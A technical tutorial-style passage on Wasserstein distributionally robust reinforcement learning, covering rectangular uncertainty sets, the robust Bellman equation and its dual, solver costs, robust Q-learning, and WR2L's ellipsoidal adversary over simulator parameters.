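If the agent takes action 1 with probability x, it earns x on average in model A and 1−x in model B. An adversary that must pick A or B holds it to the smaller of these, so the agent does best with x = ½, which guarantees it ½. An adversary that chooses separately for each action picks the patchwork, where both actions earn 0. Every policy then earns 0, so the objective gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, as with an unlimited adversary. This happens because the rectangular set doesn't preserve the designer's belief that one action was always good.

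Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary's set of allowed dynamics is rectangular and compact, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, so choosing actions at random or remembering the past can't improve the worst case.

Under a milder condition, *s-rectangularity*, the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions available there. The set containing only A and B satisfies it, so the coin toss keeps its guarantee of ½. Memory can also help, but only if the set has gaps. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, an agent with memory did better by finding out which action led to the good state. Adding a model in which both actions lead there half the time lowers the best guarantee back to 2.37, the return from tossing a coin, because in that model there is nothing to find out. Grand-Clément shows that a policy without memory is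 optimal for every s-rectangular set that is convex and compact.

Rectangularity does not always make the adversary stronger. If a longer pole is worse in every state and for every push, an adversary that chooses the length separately for each state and push will pick the longest pole everywhere, and so will one that must commit to a single length. The two adversaries differ only when different states or actions have different worst models.

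Designers accept this drawback because rectangularity lets them compute the worst case step by step, with a recursion called the robust Bellman equation. Grand-Clément proves that this recursion gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set becomes s-rectangular once we add all the mixtures of its models.

Some non-rectangular sets are still tractable in special cases. In a card game, for example, each action might lead, with known probabilities, to one of three decks, and the next state is the card drawn. Only the composition of the decks is uncertain. The uncertainty set is not rectangular, because different actions can lead to the same deck. Finding the worst composition is easy if the reward depends only on the present card and the action, because the worst composition of each deck is then the same whichever action led to it.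 An adversary that chooses separately for each state-action pair therefore gains nothing. If the reward can also depend on the next card, the problem is NP-hard even with a single deck.

### An adversary that commits and one that changes its mind

Nilim and El Ghaoui's result that an adversary with fixed dynamics and one with changing dynamics are equivalent over an infinite horizon depends on rectangularity. Grand-Clément covers the general case, where U may not be rectangular. If the adversary sees the current state and action and can choose again at every step, the best guarantee against it is the same as against an adversary that commits once to a model from the smallest rectangular set containing U. That set includes every model built by taking the transition distribution for each state-action pair from any model in U. If U is already rectangular and compact, commitment makes no difference.

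An adversary that can change the dynamics over time can do much more damage than one that must commit to a single choice. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, left and right, and no decisions to make. The system earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The adversary chooses the probability λ that the next state is left, and λ must be the same from both states. Suppose the system starts on the left and γ = 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10. An adversary that commits to one λ does best with about 0.47, which leaves a return of 4.99. An adversary that can change λ at each step sends the system right, then left, then right again, and the return is 0. It can do this by counting steps, without observing the state.

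Memory also doesn't help the agent when the adversary can keep changing the dynamics. In the three-state example, if the adversary can reassign the two actions at every visit, the agent learns nothing about the current visit from the previous one, so its best guarantee is again 2.37.

The designer should choose between the two adversaries based on the kind of error they expect. The length of a pole does not change during a run, so an adversary that varies it from step to step represents a machine that can't exist. Wind and uneven ground do change during a run, so the more powerful adversary is appropriate for them.

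WR2L's adversary commits to one set of simulator settings for the whole run. Because the policy sees only the current state, the agent cannot use its first few pushes to work out the pole length. It can only look for behaviour that works tolerably well for many lengths. WR2L therefore gives up some of the return available against a committed adversary.

### Balls of models and balls of distributions over models

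Each point in the balls described so far is a model, but other papers use balls whose points are probability distributions over models. The names are similar, so readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of ball for a result about the other.

In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) estimate a transition table from each of n recorded episodes by counting how often each state followed each state and action. Their ball is centred on the distribution that gives each of these n tables probability 1/n. The adversary may replace this centre with any distribution over tables within W1 distance α of it, where α is set separately for each state.

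The ground cost here is a norm of the difference between two tables, not a distance between states. If the norm compares the tables entry by entry, changing where the cart lands from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as changing it from 0 to 10. This removes the main reason for preferring the Wasserstein distance over total variation, unless the designer builds the distance between states into the norm.

Under certain conditions, a ball of distributions over models reduces to an ordinary uncertainty set. Grand-Clément proves this for the case where

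- the adversary chooses a distribution separately for each state, and the tables' rows for different states are independent;
- a new table is drawn at every step, and the agent does not see it;
- the set of average tables is convex and compact.

Drawing a table and then a next state from it gives the same probabilities as drawing the next state from the average table. Only the averages matter, so the problem is an ordinary robust decision process with an s-rectangular uncertainty set of average tables.

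For a Wasserstein ball around N estimated tables, the adversary replaces each estimate P̄ᵢ with a table Pᵢ, subject to

(1/N) Σᵢ d(Pᵢ, P̄ᵢ)^p ≤ α^p,

and the agent then faces the average of the new tables. Suppose one episode suggests a 20% risk of falling and another suggests 40%. Let d be the difference in risk, and let α be 0.1. The adversary can raise the average risk from 30% to 40% but no further. Two episodes that both suggested 30% would lead to exactly the same worst case. The disagreement between episodes, which a ball of distributions seems designed to capture, has no effect in this example.

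If one table stays in force for a whole episode, the spread of the distribution matters as well as its average. Suppose the risk of falling at each step is either 0 or 20%, with equal probability. If a new table is drawn at every step, the chance of lasting ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the first table stays in force, the chance is the average of 1 and 0.8¹⁰, or about 55%, even though the average table is the same. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy when the table stays in force is intractable in general, even if the distribution is known and covers only two models.

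Derman and Mannor define the value of a policy as the average of its returns under the different tables, with one table for each episode, so the reduction doesn't directly apply to their problem. They prove a lower bound instead. The worst case is at least the policy's average value under the n estimated tables minus κα, where κ depends on the policy and is at most

βγR_max/(1−γ)².

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and β is a constant. They suggest subtracting α times this upper limit from the average value, which ordinary planning methods can compute. This gives a valid guarantee, but the amount subtracted is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy looks best. A designer would need κ itself for the penalty to affect that choice.

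The two kinds of ball are easy to confuse, and accounts of earlier work disagree about which one a 2017 paper by Yang uses. Derman and Mannor list it among studies of distributions over models, while Abdullah and colleagues say it uses a ball around one particular dynamics, much as WR2L does. Zhu and colleagues also discuss it under balls of next-state distributions, together with a 2021 paper by Grand-Clément and Kroer that developed faster algorithms for larger problems. The confusion does little harm when a new table applies at every step, because both descriptions lead to a robust decision process. But the ground costs may still differ, so a budget from one kind of ball has no meaning in the other.

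### Choosing the budget

Zhu and colleagues warn that these methods fail when the radius of the ball is poorly calibrated. A designer can base the radius on data, engineering tolerances or trial and error.

When the ball is built from data, the aim is for it to contain the true dynamics with high probability. The real return is then at least the computed worst case with at least that probability, a result Grand-Clément includes as an exercise. This approach is cautious because the bound may well hold even when the true model lies outside the ball. It is especially cautious for a pairwise ball, where every pair has to be right at once. With 1,000 separately estimated pairs and an overall confidence of 95%, each pair needs 99.995% confidence by the simplest calculation.

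Derman and Mannor derive a radius for their balls of distributions over models. If n is the number of recorded transitions from a state, δ is the accepted probability of failure and m is the number of states times the number of actions, the radius for m above 2 is

α = c₀ · ( log(c₁/δ) / (c₂n) )^(1/m)

once n is large enough, where c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend only on m. With less data the radius is c₀, which is large enough to take in every possible table. The exponent is the difficulty. With ten states and two actions, m is 20, so halving the radius takes 2²⁰ times as much data, or about a million times. The theorem shows that a guarantee is possible, but I doubt that anyone could use the formula to choose a budget for a robot.

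Measuring the simulator's errors directly is more practical. The engineer records transitions on the real machine, starts the simulator from the same states with the same actions, and compares the next states. If the machine has little noise, the engineer can base the budget for the average rule on the mean squared gap, and the budget for the pairwise rule on a high percentile of the squared gap. For example, a typical gap of 0.05 and a 99th percentile of 0.15 would give budgets of about 0.0025 and 0.0225. If the machine is noisy, the gap between two single outcomes includes the noise and overstates the error, so the engineer has to repeat the same action many times and compare the distributions. This method also can't measure errors in states that the machine has never visited.

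The adversary's budget can be set from engineering tolerances. An engineer may know that the pole's length is right to within 10% and the friction to within 20%. Running the simulator at these limits shows how far the next states move. Suppose the longer pole shifts them by 0.03 and the extra friction shifts them by 0.04 in a perpendicular direction. Together they shift them by 0.05, so a budget of 0.0025 on W2 squared just includes the worst combination.

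The ball also includes models that the engineer has ruled out. An adversary that leaves the friction alone can use the whole budget on the pole and make it almost 17% longer. Limiting each setting to its tolerance as well excludes these models. If there are only two or three tolerances and they are reliable, they may be enough on their own, and the Wasserstein limit adds little. The Wasserstein limit is more useful when there are many settings and they are unlikely to all be at their worst together. Checking every combination of extremes also becomes laborious with many settings, since 11 settings have 2,048 combinations and 21 have over two million.

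The budget also depends on the length of the simulator's time step. If an error builds up steadily, halving the step roughly halves the shift in each step and divides its square by four. A budget of 0.01 at 50 steps a second is then equivalent to about 0.0025 at 100 steps a second. Keeping the budget at 0.01 in the faster simulator would allow the adversary about twice the error.

Abdullah and colleagues treat the budget ε as a setting for the "degree of robustness", which the designer can choose by a sweep. The designer trains a policy at each of several budgets, tests them all on a range of models and keeps the one with the best balance between normal and worst-case performance. If ε limits W2 squared, it makes sense to multiply it by four at each step, which doubles the allowed shift. The final test should use different models from those used to choose the budget, or the chosen policy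 will look better than it is.

Training and testing will usually show if the budget ε is badly wrong. It is probably too small if the policy behaves almost exactly like one trained with ε = 0, or if recorded transitions from the real machine often lie outside the ball. A real return that stays below the computed worst case over many runs is stronger evidence. It means that either the machine lies outside the ball or training never found the worst model in it.

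When the budget is too large, performance on the reference model drops sharply and the worst-case return is hardly better than a controller that does nothing would get. An engineer can also inspect the model the adversary chose, which in WR2L is a short list of physical settings, and judge whether such a machine could exist. If the list includes a pole three times its normal length, the policy is being trained for the wrong machine.

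## Small problems: computing the adversary's best move exactly

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and each state-action pair has its own Wasserstein ball, a computer can find the adversary's best move exactly. The set of dynamics the adversary can choose from is then rectangular, so the adversary's problem splits into one small problem for each pair. In this section, the budget ε limits the W1 distance unless otherwise noted.

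### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest discounted return that the agent can guarantee from state s. If it takes action a, it collects the reward r(s,a) and moves to some next state s', where its best guarantee is V(s'). The adversary picks the distribution of s' with the lowest expected V, and the agent picks the action that leaves it best off:

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s,a) + γ · min over P in B(s,a) of E_P[V(s')] )

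This is the *robust Bellman equation*, where B(s,a) contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the reference P₀(·|s,a) is within the budget. The ordinary Bellman equation has the expectation under P₀ in place of the minimum.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by putting any guess for V into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Suppose two guesses differ by at most c in every state. Their expected values under any one distribution then differ by at most c, and so do their lowest expected values over the ball. Discounting reduces this bound to γc, and choosing the best action can't increase it. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, a property called *contraction*, and all guesses approach the equation's only solution. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 44 rounds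 if γ = 0.9 and 459 if γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément notes that the computation required by most algorithms for discounted problems grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

Once we have V, the agent takes the action that attains the maximum in each state. This policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, prove that such a policy is optimal even with infinitely many states, and that the adversary can also keep to one model throughout. They assume that the state space and the set of actions in each state are compact, and that the robust value of an action has no jumps that would leave the agent without a best action. Without compactness, there might be an endless series of better actions and no best one.

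A cart on an unlimited rail breaks this assumption. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018) covers such cases by letting costs grow with distance from the origin. The costs must be bounded by a weight function that grows on average by a factor β < 1/γ per step. The errors then shrink by a factor of γβ per round.

Yang's adversary also differs slightly in that it picks the distribution of a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a Wasserstein ball around recorded samples. The next state is a known function of the state, the action and this disturbance. The same ball applies in every state, so if it contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the guarantee for the whole run also holds with 95% probability.

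### The adversary's step as a linear programme

Fix one state-action pair. The adversary chooses a coupling π, where π(x,y) is the probability moved from reference outcome x to new outcome y. It solves

minimise Σ π(x,y) V(y)

subject to

- Σ over y of π(x,y) = P₀(x) for every x;
- Σ π(x,y) d(x,y) ≤ ε;
- π(x,y) ≥ 0 for every x and y.

The row totals must match the reference, but the column totals are free because they form the new distribution the adversary chooses. If the limit is on W2 squared, d(x,y)² replaces d(x,y). If the reward depends on the next state, r(s,a,y) + γV(y) replaces V(y).

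The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software can solve the problem. With n states there are up to n² variables. If m outcomes are possible under the reference, the programme has m row constraints and one budget constraint, so by a basic result of linear programming there is an optimal plan with at most m + 1 nonzero entries. Every row needs at least one, so at most one row can have two. In this plan, the adversary therefore sends each reference outcome to a single destination, except perhaps for one outcome that it splits between two.

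Suppose there are three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with values 0, 8 and 10, and the distance between two states is the difference between their numbers. The reference always leads to state 2, and the budget is 0.2. Moving probability to state 1 lowers the value by 2 over one unit of distance, while moving it to state 0 lowers the value by 10 over two units, or 5 per unit. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget to move 10% of the probability to state 0, since 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The expected value falls from 10 to 9. Moving 20% to state 1 would have lowered it only to 9.6.

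### Replacing the budget with a price

The dual problem gives the same answer without a search over distributions. Instead of capping the total distance, charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of distance, and refund λε for the budget it was allowed. For any plan within the budget, the charge is at most the refund, so

E[V(Y)] ≥ E[ V(Y) + λ d(X,Y) ] − λε

where X is the reference outcome and Y is where the adversary sends it. With no cap left, the adversary can decide separately for each reference outcome x, and its best destination is the y that minimises V(y) + λd(x,y). Hence every price gives a lower bound on the worst case. *Strong duality* is the statement that the best price gives the worst case exactly:

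min over P in B(s,a) of E_P[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of ( −λε + E_P₀[ min over y of ( V(y) + λ d(X,y) ) ] )

Kuhn and colleagues describe the general case, in which taking the dual turns the adversary's problem, with infinitely many variables and finitely many constraints, into one with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Here the only variable is λ, and the search over y handles the constraints.

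In the three-state example, the reference outcome is always 2, so the expression to maximise is −0.2λ + min(10, 8+λ, 2λ).

| Price λ | Cheapest destination | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State 0 | 0 |
| 2 | State 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | State 0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | State 0 or 2 | 9 |
| 6 | State 2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | State 2 | 8 |

The maximum is 9 at λ = 5, which agrees with the linear programme. A badly chosen λ makes the computed value too low, so the error is on the cautious side.

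The optimal λ is also the rate at which the expected value falls as the budget grows. Here λ is 5, so raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the expected value by 5 × 0.1, from 9 to 8.5. At a budget of 2, the adversary can send everything to state 0, so more budget does no further harm and the optimal λ is 0. Hou and colleagues give γλ as the rate at which the optimal value of the whole problem worsens as the budget grows. Their formula counts the extra harm at only one step, although the adversary has the larger budget at every step. If λ were 5 everywhere and γ were 0.9, their formula would give 4.5, but the full rate would be γλ/(1−γ) = 45.

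The dual is less helpful for finding the worst model. At λ = 5, staying at state 2 and moving to state 0 tie at 10, so the minimisation over y doesn't determine that exactly 10% should move. The minimiser moves everything to state 0 when λ is just below 5 and nothing when λ is just above 5. A program that needs the worst distribution as well as its value has to calculate the split from the budget.

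### When strong duality holds

With finitely many states, strong duality follows from linear programming. Continuous states need a separate proof. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) compares the conditions of earlier proofs. Blanchet and Murthy's 2019 proof allows any lower semicontinuous ground cost but restricts the function whose expectation is taken. In terms of rewards, V must be lower semicontinuous, so it may jump down at a point but not up. Gao and Kleywegt's proof does not restrict V in this way, but it requires the ground cost to be a power of a metric, so it covers W1 and W2 but not the asymmetric percentage cost of Queeney and colleagues.

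The proof by Zhang and colleagues needs neither restriction, and its main idea can be seen by plotting the worst-case value against the budget. The curve never rises, since a larger budget gives the adversary more choice. It is also convex. If the adversary mixes its best plans for two budgets half and half, it uses the average of the two budgets and achieves the average of the two values, so the worst case at the average budget is at least as low. A convex curve is the upper envelope of the straight lines that touch it from below. The height at zero budget of the line with slope −λ is the value of the game in which the adversary is penalized λ per unit of distance and has no cap. The dual value is the height of the highest of these lines at the budget ε. In the example, the curve is the line 10 − 5ε until it reaches zero at ε = 2.

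The remaining condition is that choosing the worst y separately for each x must give the same result as choosing a whole plan at once. This condition concerns only whether certain functions are measurable, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is both necessary and sufficient.

Their result covers every budget above zero but can fail at zero. Suppose that the value is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, and the reference always leads to 0. The worst-case value is 1 with no budget, but any positive budget lets the adversary shift the outcome slightly, and the worst-case value drops to 0. The dual gives 0 in both cases. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching an exact position, even the smallest positive budget lets the adversary remove the whole reward, so it is better to reward closeness.

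### What the exact solvers cost

When the ball is defined by distances between states, the dual can be solved by a simple search over λ. For each trial value, the algorithm compares all S possible destinations for every outcome that is possible under the reference. This takes about S comparisons for a deterministic simulator, which has one reference outcome, and about S² if the reference can lead to any state. The dual objective is concave in λ, so bisection finds its maximum, and 20 halvings narrow the search interval about a millionfold.

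The best-known specialised solvers are Yang's 2017 convex programme and its successors. They instead use a ball of distributions over transition tables, centred on N tables estimated from data. The adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state, so the best policy may have to randomise.

Yang's method solves one convex programme per state in every round of the Bellman recursion. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2020) instead takes gradient steps for both players that need little computation, without solving these programmes fully. It updates the values only approximately in between and returns a weighted average of the policies along the way. In their tests, this was at least twice as fast as value iteration, even with ten states, 30 actions and 30 tables.

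Yu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, return to exact updates but split each one into smaller problems. They guess the robust value of a state and compute the smallest budget with which the adversary could push every action down to that guess. If this exceeds the actual budget, the guess is too low. Otherwise, it is at or above the robust value, so repeatedly halving the interval finds the answer. Within this search, a second search over a Lagrange multiplier lets them handle the N tables separately, and each table then takes little more computation than a sort. The table below compares the computation required for A actions and a tolerance δ.

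| Solver | Cost of one update at one state | Growth when S doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Yang's programme with an interior-point method | N^3.5 · A^3.5 · S^3.5 · log(1/δ) | about 11 times |
| Grand-Clément and Kroer | N · A^2.5 · S^2.5 · log S · δ^−1.5 | about 6 times |
| Yu and colleagues, W1 | A · S · log S + N · A · S · log²(1/δ) | about 2 times |

The growth figures leave out logarithmic factors. Each additional correct digit makes the first-order method about 32 times slower but slows the other two only mildly. In experiments with 50 to 110 states, the fast updates beat both the first-order method and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Yu and colleagues report a speedup of several orders of magnitude.

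These speeds do not carry over to a ball built on distances between states. With a single table and a single action, the W1 version of the table-based ball limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. In the three-state example, a limit of 0.2 again lets the adversary move 10% of the probability to state 0, so the answer is still 9, but this match is a coincidence. If state 0 were 20 units from state 2, with all else unchanged, the table-based adversary could still move 10%, but the state-based one could move only 1%.

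### Learning the robust values by trial

Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy without solving the Bellman equation in full. It keeps a table of Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, and after each step moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, change the target. With f(y) for the reward plus the discounted value of next state y, and x' for the state actually reached, the entry moves towards

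min over y of ( f(y) + λ d(x',y) ) − λε.

This is the dual with one sample in place of the expectation. Neufeld and Sester prove that the table converges to the exact robust values with probability 1 if the agent keeps visiting every pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They do not say how fast it converges. Besides samples, the method needs the full reference distribution to find the best λ with a numerical optimiser at every step.

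The distance can rule out changes that make no sense. If the state includes a record of past prices, for example, Neufeld and Sester make the distance infinite for any change to that record, so the adversary can change only the next price.

They also bound how far the robust value can fall below the best return under the true dynamics, provided the true dynamics lie in the ball. The bound is proportional to ε and simplifies to 2L_r(1+γ)ε / ((1−γ)(1−γL_P)), where L_r and L_P measure how sharply the rewards and the true dynamics change between neighbouring states and actions, and γL_P must be below 1. With L_r = L_P = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 380ε, so a budget of ε = 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 3.8.

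One of their experiments is a betting game. The agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet a dollar that the next throw will have more heads, or fewer, or not bet. A tie loses. The reference has fair coins. The ball of radius ε includes ten biased coins if their probability of heads is within ε/10 of 0.5. After training, each policy played 100,000 rounds with coins of various biases, and made these profits in dollars:

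| Probability of heads | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −31,386 | −18,438 | −1,567 | 22,892 | 35,082 |
| Robust, ε = 0.5 | −24,728 | 4,554 | 16,491 | 13,323 | 9,920 |
| Robust, ε = 1 | −8,174 | 15,201 | 11,091 | 4,387 | 2,050 |
| Robust, ε = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy with ε = 2 never bets. The policy with ε = 1 has a guarantee for biases down to 0.4, but at 0.4 it earned less than a fifth of what the ordinary policy did. It earned more than the ordinary policy only at biases of 0.3 and below, which are outside its Wasserstein ball.

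The reason is that biased coins are far from the worst models in the ball. Suppose the last throw had three heads. With fair coins, a bet on more heads wins 83% of the time, for an average gain of 0.66. An adversary with ε = 0.5 turns every result of four heads into three, and about 15% of all throws from five heads into three. Ignoring later rounds, the average gain is now −0.05, so the robust policy doesn't bet. It passes up a bet that is good with fair coins to guard against dynamics that the coins could never produce, since no set of ten equally biased coins behaves like this and the adversary can choose a different distortion after every throw.

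### Problems without a discount factor

The operator of a factory that runs for years may care about average reward per step, with no discounting. The contraction argument then fails, because it relied on γ to shrink the gap between two guesses. Without γ, a guess that is 5 higher than another in every state is still 5 higher after an update.

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by ignoring constant shifts and measuring only how the gap varies from state to state. This variation does shrink if runs from different starting states have enough chance of reaching the same states. Their proof assumes this overlap under the reference and limits the radius of the ball. The limit makes sense because a strong adversary could create a state that the system never leaves, and the average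 reward would then depend on the starting state.

The Q-learning method of Xu and colleagues learns robust values within an error δ using a number of samples that grows as 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times the samples. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. The method needs only samples from the reference dynamics, but this makes the dual harder to estimate. The best dual multiplier for a small sample partly fits random variation in that sample, so the plain estimate of the worst-case value is too high on average. Xu and colleagues combine samples of different sizes to reduce this bias.

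Safety limits increase the number of samples needed. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a policy with a low average cost that also keeps other averages, such as energy use, below set limits under the worst dynamics. For an error of δ, the number of samples grows as 1/δ⁴ if some policy meets the limits with a margin, and as 1/δ⁶ otherwise, so halving the error takes 16 or 64 times as many samples. A common approach to constrained problems adds a penalty for breaking each limit, but strong duality between the policy and these penalties can fail here. The duality for the Wasserstein ball still holds because it concerns the adversary's choice at a single state-action pair.

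### Planning from the current state

A planner can also avoid filling in the whole table by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and builds a tree of the states it reaches. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) replace the usual average over next states with the worst case over a ball around the observed frequencies. They prove that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. The constant in this bound may depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the depth of the tree, but they do not derive how.

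They tested the planner on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent may slip and must reach a goal without falling into holes. The success rates below are for a planner whose model has a 30% chance of slipping.

| Actual chance of slipping | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation ball | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Chi-squared ball | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein ball | 58% | 32% | 20% |

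Robustness can't fully explain why the Wasserstein planner does well. In the middle column, the planner's model is correct, so an ordinary planner that had found its best policy would do at least as well as a robust one. The ordinary planner did 22 percentage points worse, so its search evidently hadn't found that policy. The worst-case updates seem to have improved the search itself, and these results don't separate that benefit from protection against a wrong model.

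When the reference can lead to any state, computing the worst case over a Wasserstein ball with arbitrary distances takes at least S² steps, because just reading the table of distances takes that many. Dam and colleagues also state an upper bound of about S log S steps for all the balls they use, which is too low for this case.

### Why exact methods fail in high dimension

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A cart with a pole has four coordinates, and dividing each into 50 levels gives 6.25 million states. A robot with 17 coordinates has 10¹⁷ states even with only ten levels for each, too many to store in a table.

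A coarse grid can also make the adversary too weak. Suppose neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart and the budget limits W2 to 0.01. On the real machine, the adversary could shift every outcome by 0.01. On the grid, its shortest move is 0.1, so it can move only 1% of the probability by one grid point. If the value changes in proportion to distance, this does a tenth of the harm, and the computed guarantee is too optimistic. A W1 budget of 0.01 would let the adversary move 10% of the probability by one grid point, which does the same harm as shifting every outcome by 0.01.

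The dual removes the search over distributions, but the program must still search for the worst next state y. In a continuous space with many coordinates, V(y) + λd(x,y) can have many local minima, and the program may stop at one that is not the global minimum. Unlike a badly chosen λ, this error makes the computed value too high. In the three-state example, a search that looked only one unit away from state 2 would miss state 0. It would choose λ = 2 and return a worst case of 9.6 instead of the correct 9.

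A grid isn't always necessary. When the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and a Wasserstein penalty replaces the hard budget, Yang derives the best policy from a matrix equation. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses the dual to derive policy gradients for finite-horizon problems without a table of values. But most robots have neither linear dynamics nor a value function that a computer can search exhaustively. The designer then has to either give the adversary fewer choices, such as a handful of simulator settings, or accept an approximate search for the worst next state and lose the exact guarantee.

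## Large problems, first route: an adversary that changes a simulator's parameters

WR2L makes the adversary's problem manageable by letting it change only the simulator's physical settings. Let φ be the vector of these settings, and let P_φ be the dynamics the simulator produces from them. The vector stays short however many states the robot has. The drawback is a smaller set of models, because the adversary can choose only those the simulator can represent.

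Varying such settings is common. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes many studies that train on altered masses or friction coefficients, some using domain randomisation.

### Why the adversary doesn't control a neural network

Abdullah and colleagues first tried letting φ be the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state. This would have allowed a much wider range of dynamics, but the adversary found models that broke the laws of physics. For instance, the angle of the pole on the cart could change without any angular velocity.

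A Wasserstein limit doesn't stop an adversary that controls a network's weights from producing physically impossible motion. Over a short time step h, a real pole's new angle is roughly its old angle plus h times its angular velocity. A network has to learn this relation from data, and the adversary can undo it by changing the weights. If W2 squared may be at most 0.01, the adversary can shift the angle by 0.1 radians at every step and leave the velocity unchanged. At 50 steps a second, a pole with a recorded velocity of zero then turns at 5 radians a second. A simulator computes the angle from the velocity whatever the masses and frictions are, so changing those settings keeps the relation intact.

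*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to learned dynamics, using a diffusion model to generate difficult trajectories. Its policies outperformed the alternatives in most test environments when physical parameters changed. The paper's hypothesis is that the generated trajectories are hard but still plausible. If so, the trouble in 2019 came from giving the adversary free control of the weights, and learned models may still be usable if the adversary is better restricted.

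### Turning the budget into an ellipsoid

Let φ₀ be the simulator's default settings, and let W(φ) be the squared W2 distance between P_φ and the reference dynamics, averaged over the pool of state-action pairs. The adversary must keep W(φ) at or below ε. The exact set of settings that satisfy this may have an awkward shape, so WR2L replaces W with its second-order Taylor expansion around φ₀. With Δ = φ − φ₀,

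W(φ) ≈ W(φ₀) + ∇W(φ₀)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH₀Δ

where H₀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of W at φ₀.

The first term is zero because the reference is at distance zero from itself. The second is zero because W is never negative, so φ₀ is a minimum and the gradient vanishes there. What remains is the constraint

½ΔᵀH₀Δ ≤ ε,

which describes an ellipsoid centred on φ₀. Squaring the distance is essential here. W2 without the square grows roughly in proportion to the size of Δ, so it has a kink at φ₀ and no Hessian.

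For a deterministic simulator, H₀ has a simple form. Let f(s,a;φ) be the next state and let J be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to φ, with one column per setting. A small change Δ moves the single next state by about JΔ, so W2 squared is about the squared length of that move, ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. Averaging this over the pool and comparing it with ½ΔᵀH₀Δ gives

H₀ = 2E[JᵀJ].

This is the exact Hessian because, when we differentiate W twice, the second derivatives of f are multiplied by f(s,a;φ) − f(s,a;φ₀), which is zero at φ₀.

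To illustrate what H₀ measures, suppose a sliding block has velocity v, mass m and damping c, and a push u changes its velocity to v + h(u − cv)/m. With m = c = 1 and h = 0.1, the derivatives of the new velocity with respect to mass and damping are −0.1(u − v) and −0.1v. Suppose the pool contains two situations, both with a push of 1. In one, the block is at rest, so only its mass affects the next velocity. In the other, it moves at speed 1 and damping balances the push, so only the damping affects the next velocity. H₀ is then diag(0.01, 0.01), and a budget of 0.0002 lets the adversary change either the mass or the damping by about 20%.

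Engineers use almost the same matrix to estimate a robot's physical settings from recorded motion, a task called *system identification*. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) sums JᵀJ along a trajectory and divides by the noise variance σ². This approximates the Fisher information matrix F, whose inverse is a lower bound on the covariance of any unbiased estimate of the settings. Over the same T state-action pairs, H₀ equals 2σ²F/T. The ellipsoid is therefore longest in the directions that the data would determine least well, which is where a cautious engineer would want to let the adversary change the settings most.

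The connection also weakens the case for W2 over KL in this method. If both models have the same Gaussian noise, a limit on the average KL divergence gives, to second order, an ellipsoid that differs only in size. W2 still has the advantage that its ellipsoid's size doesn't depend on how much noise the designer adds.

### The adversary's target

While the policy stays fixed, its return R(φ) depends only on the settings. Let g be the gradient of this return at the adversary's current settings φⱼ. WR2L treats the return as linear and looks for the lowest point of this linear function in the ellipsoid:

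minimise gᵀ(φ − φⱼ) subject to ½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH₀(φ − φ₀) ≤ ε.

The term gᵀφⱼ is constant, so it doesn't affect the answer. A linear function with a nonzero gradient reaches its minimum on the boundary, so the adversary spends the whole budget. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the condition for a minimum is g + λH₀Δ = 0, or Δ = −H₀⁻¹g/λ. Substituting this into ½ΔᵀH₀Δ = ε gives λ = √(gᵀH₀⁻¹g/(2ε)), and hence the target

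φ* = φ₀ − √( 2ε / (gᵀH₀⁻¹g) ) · H₀⁻¹g.

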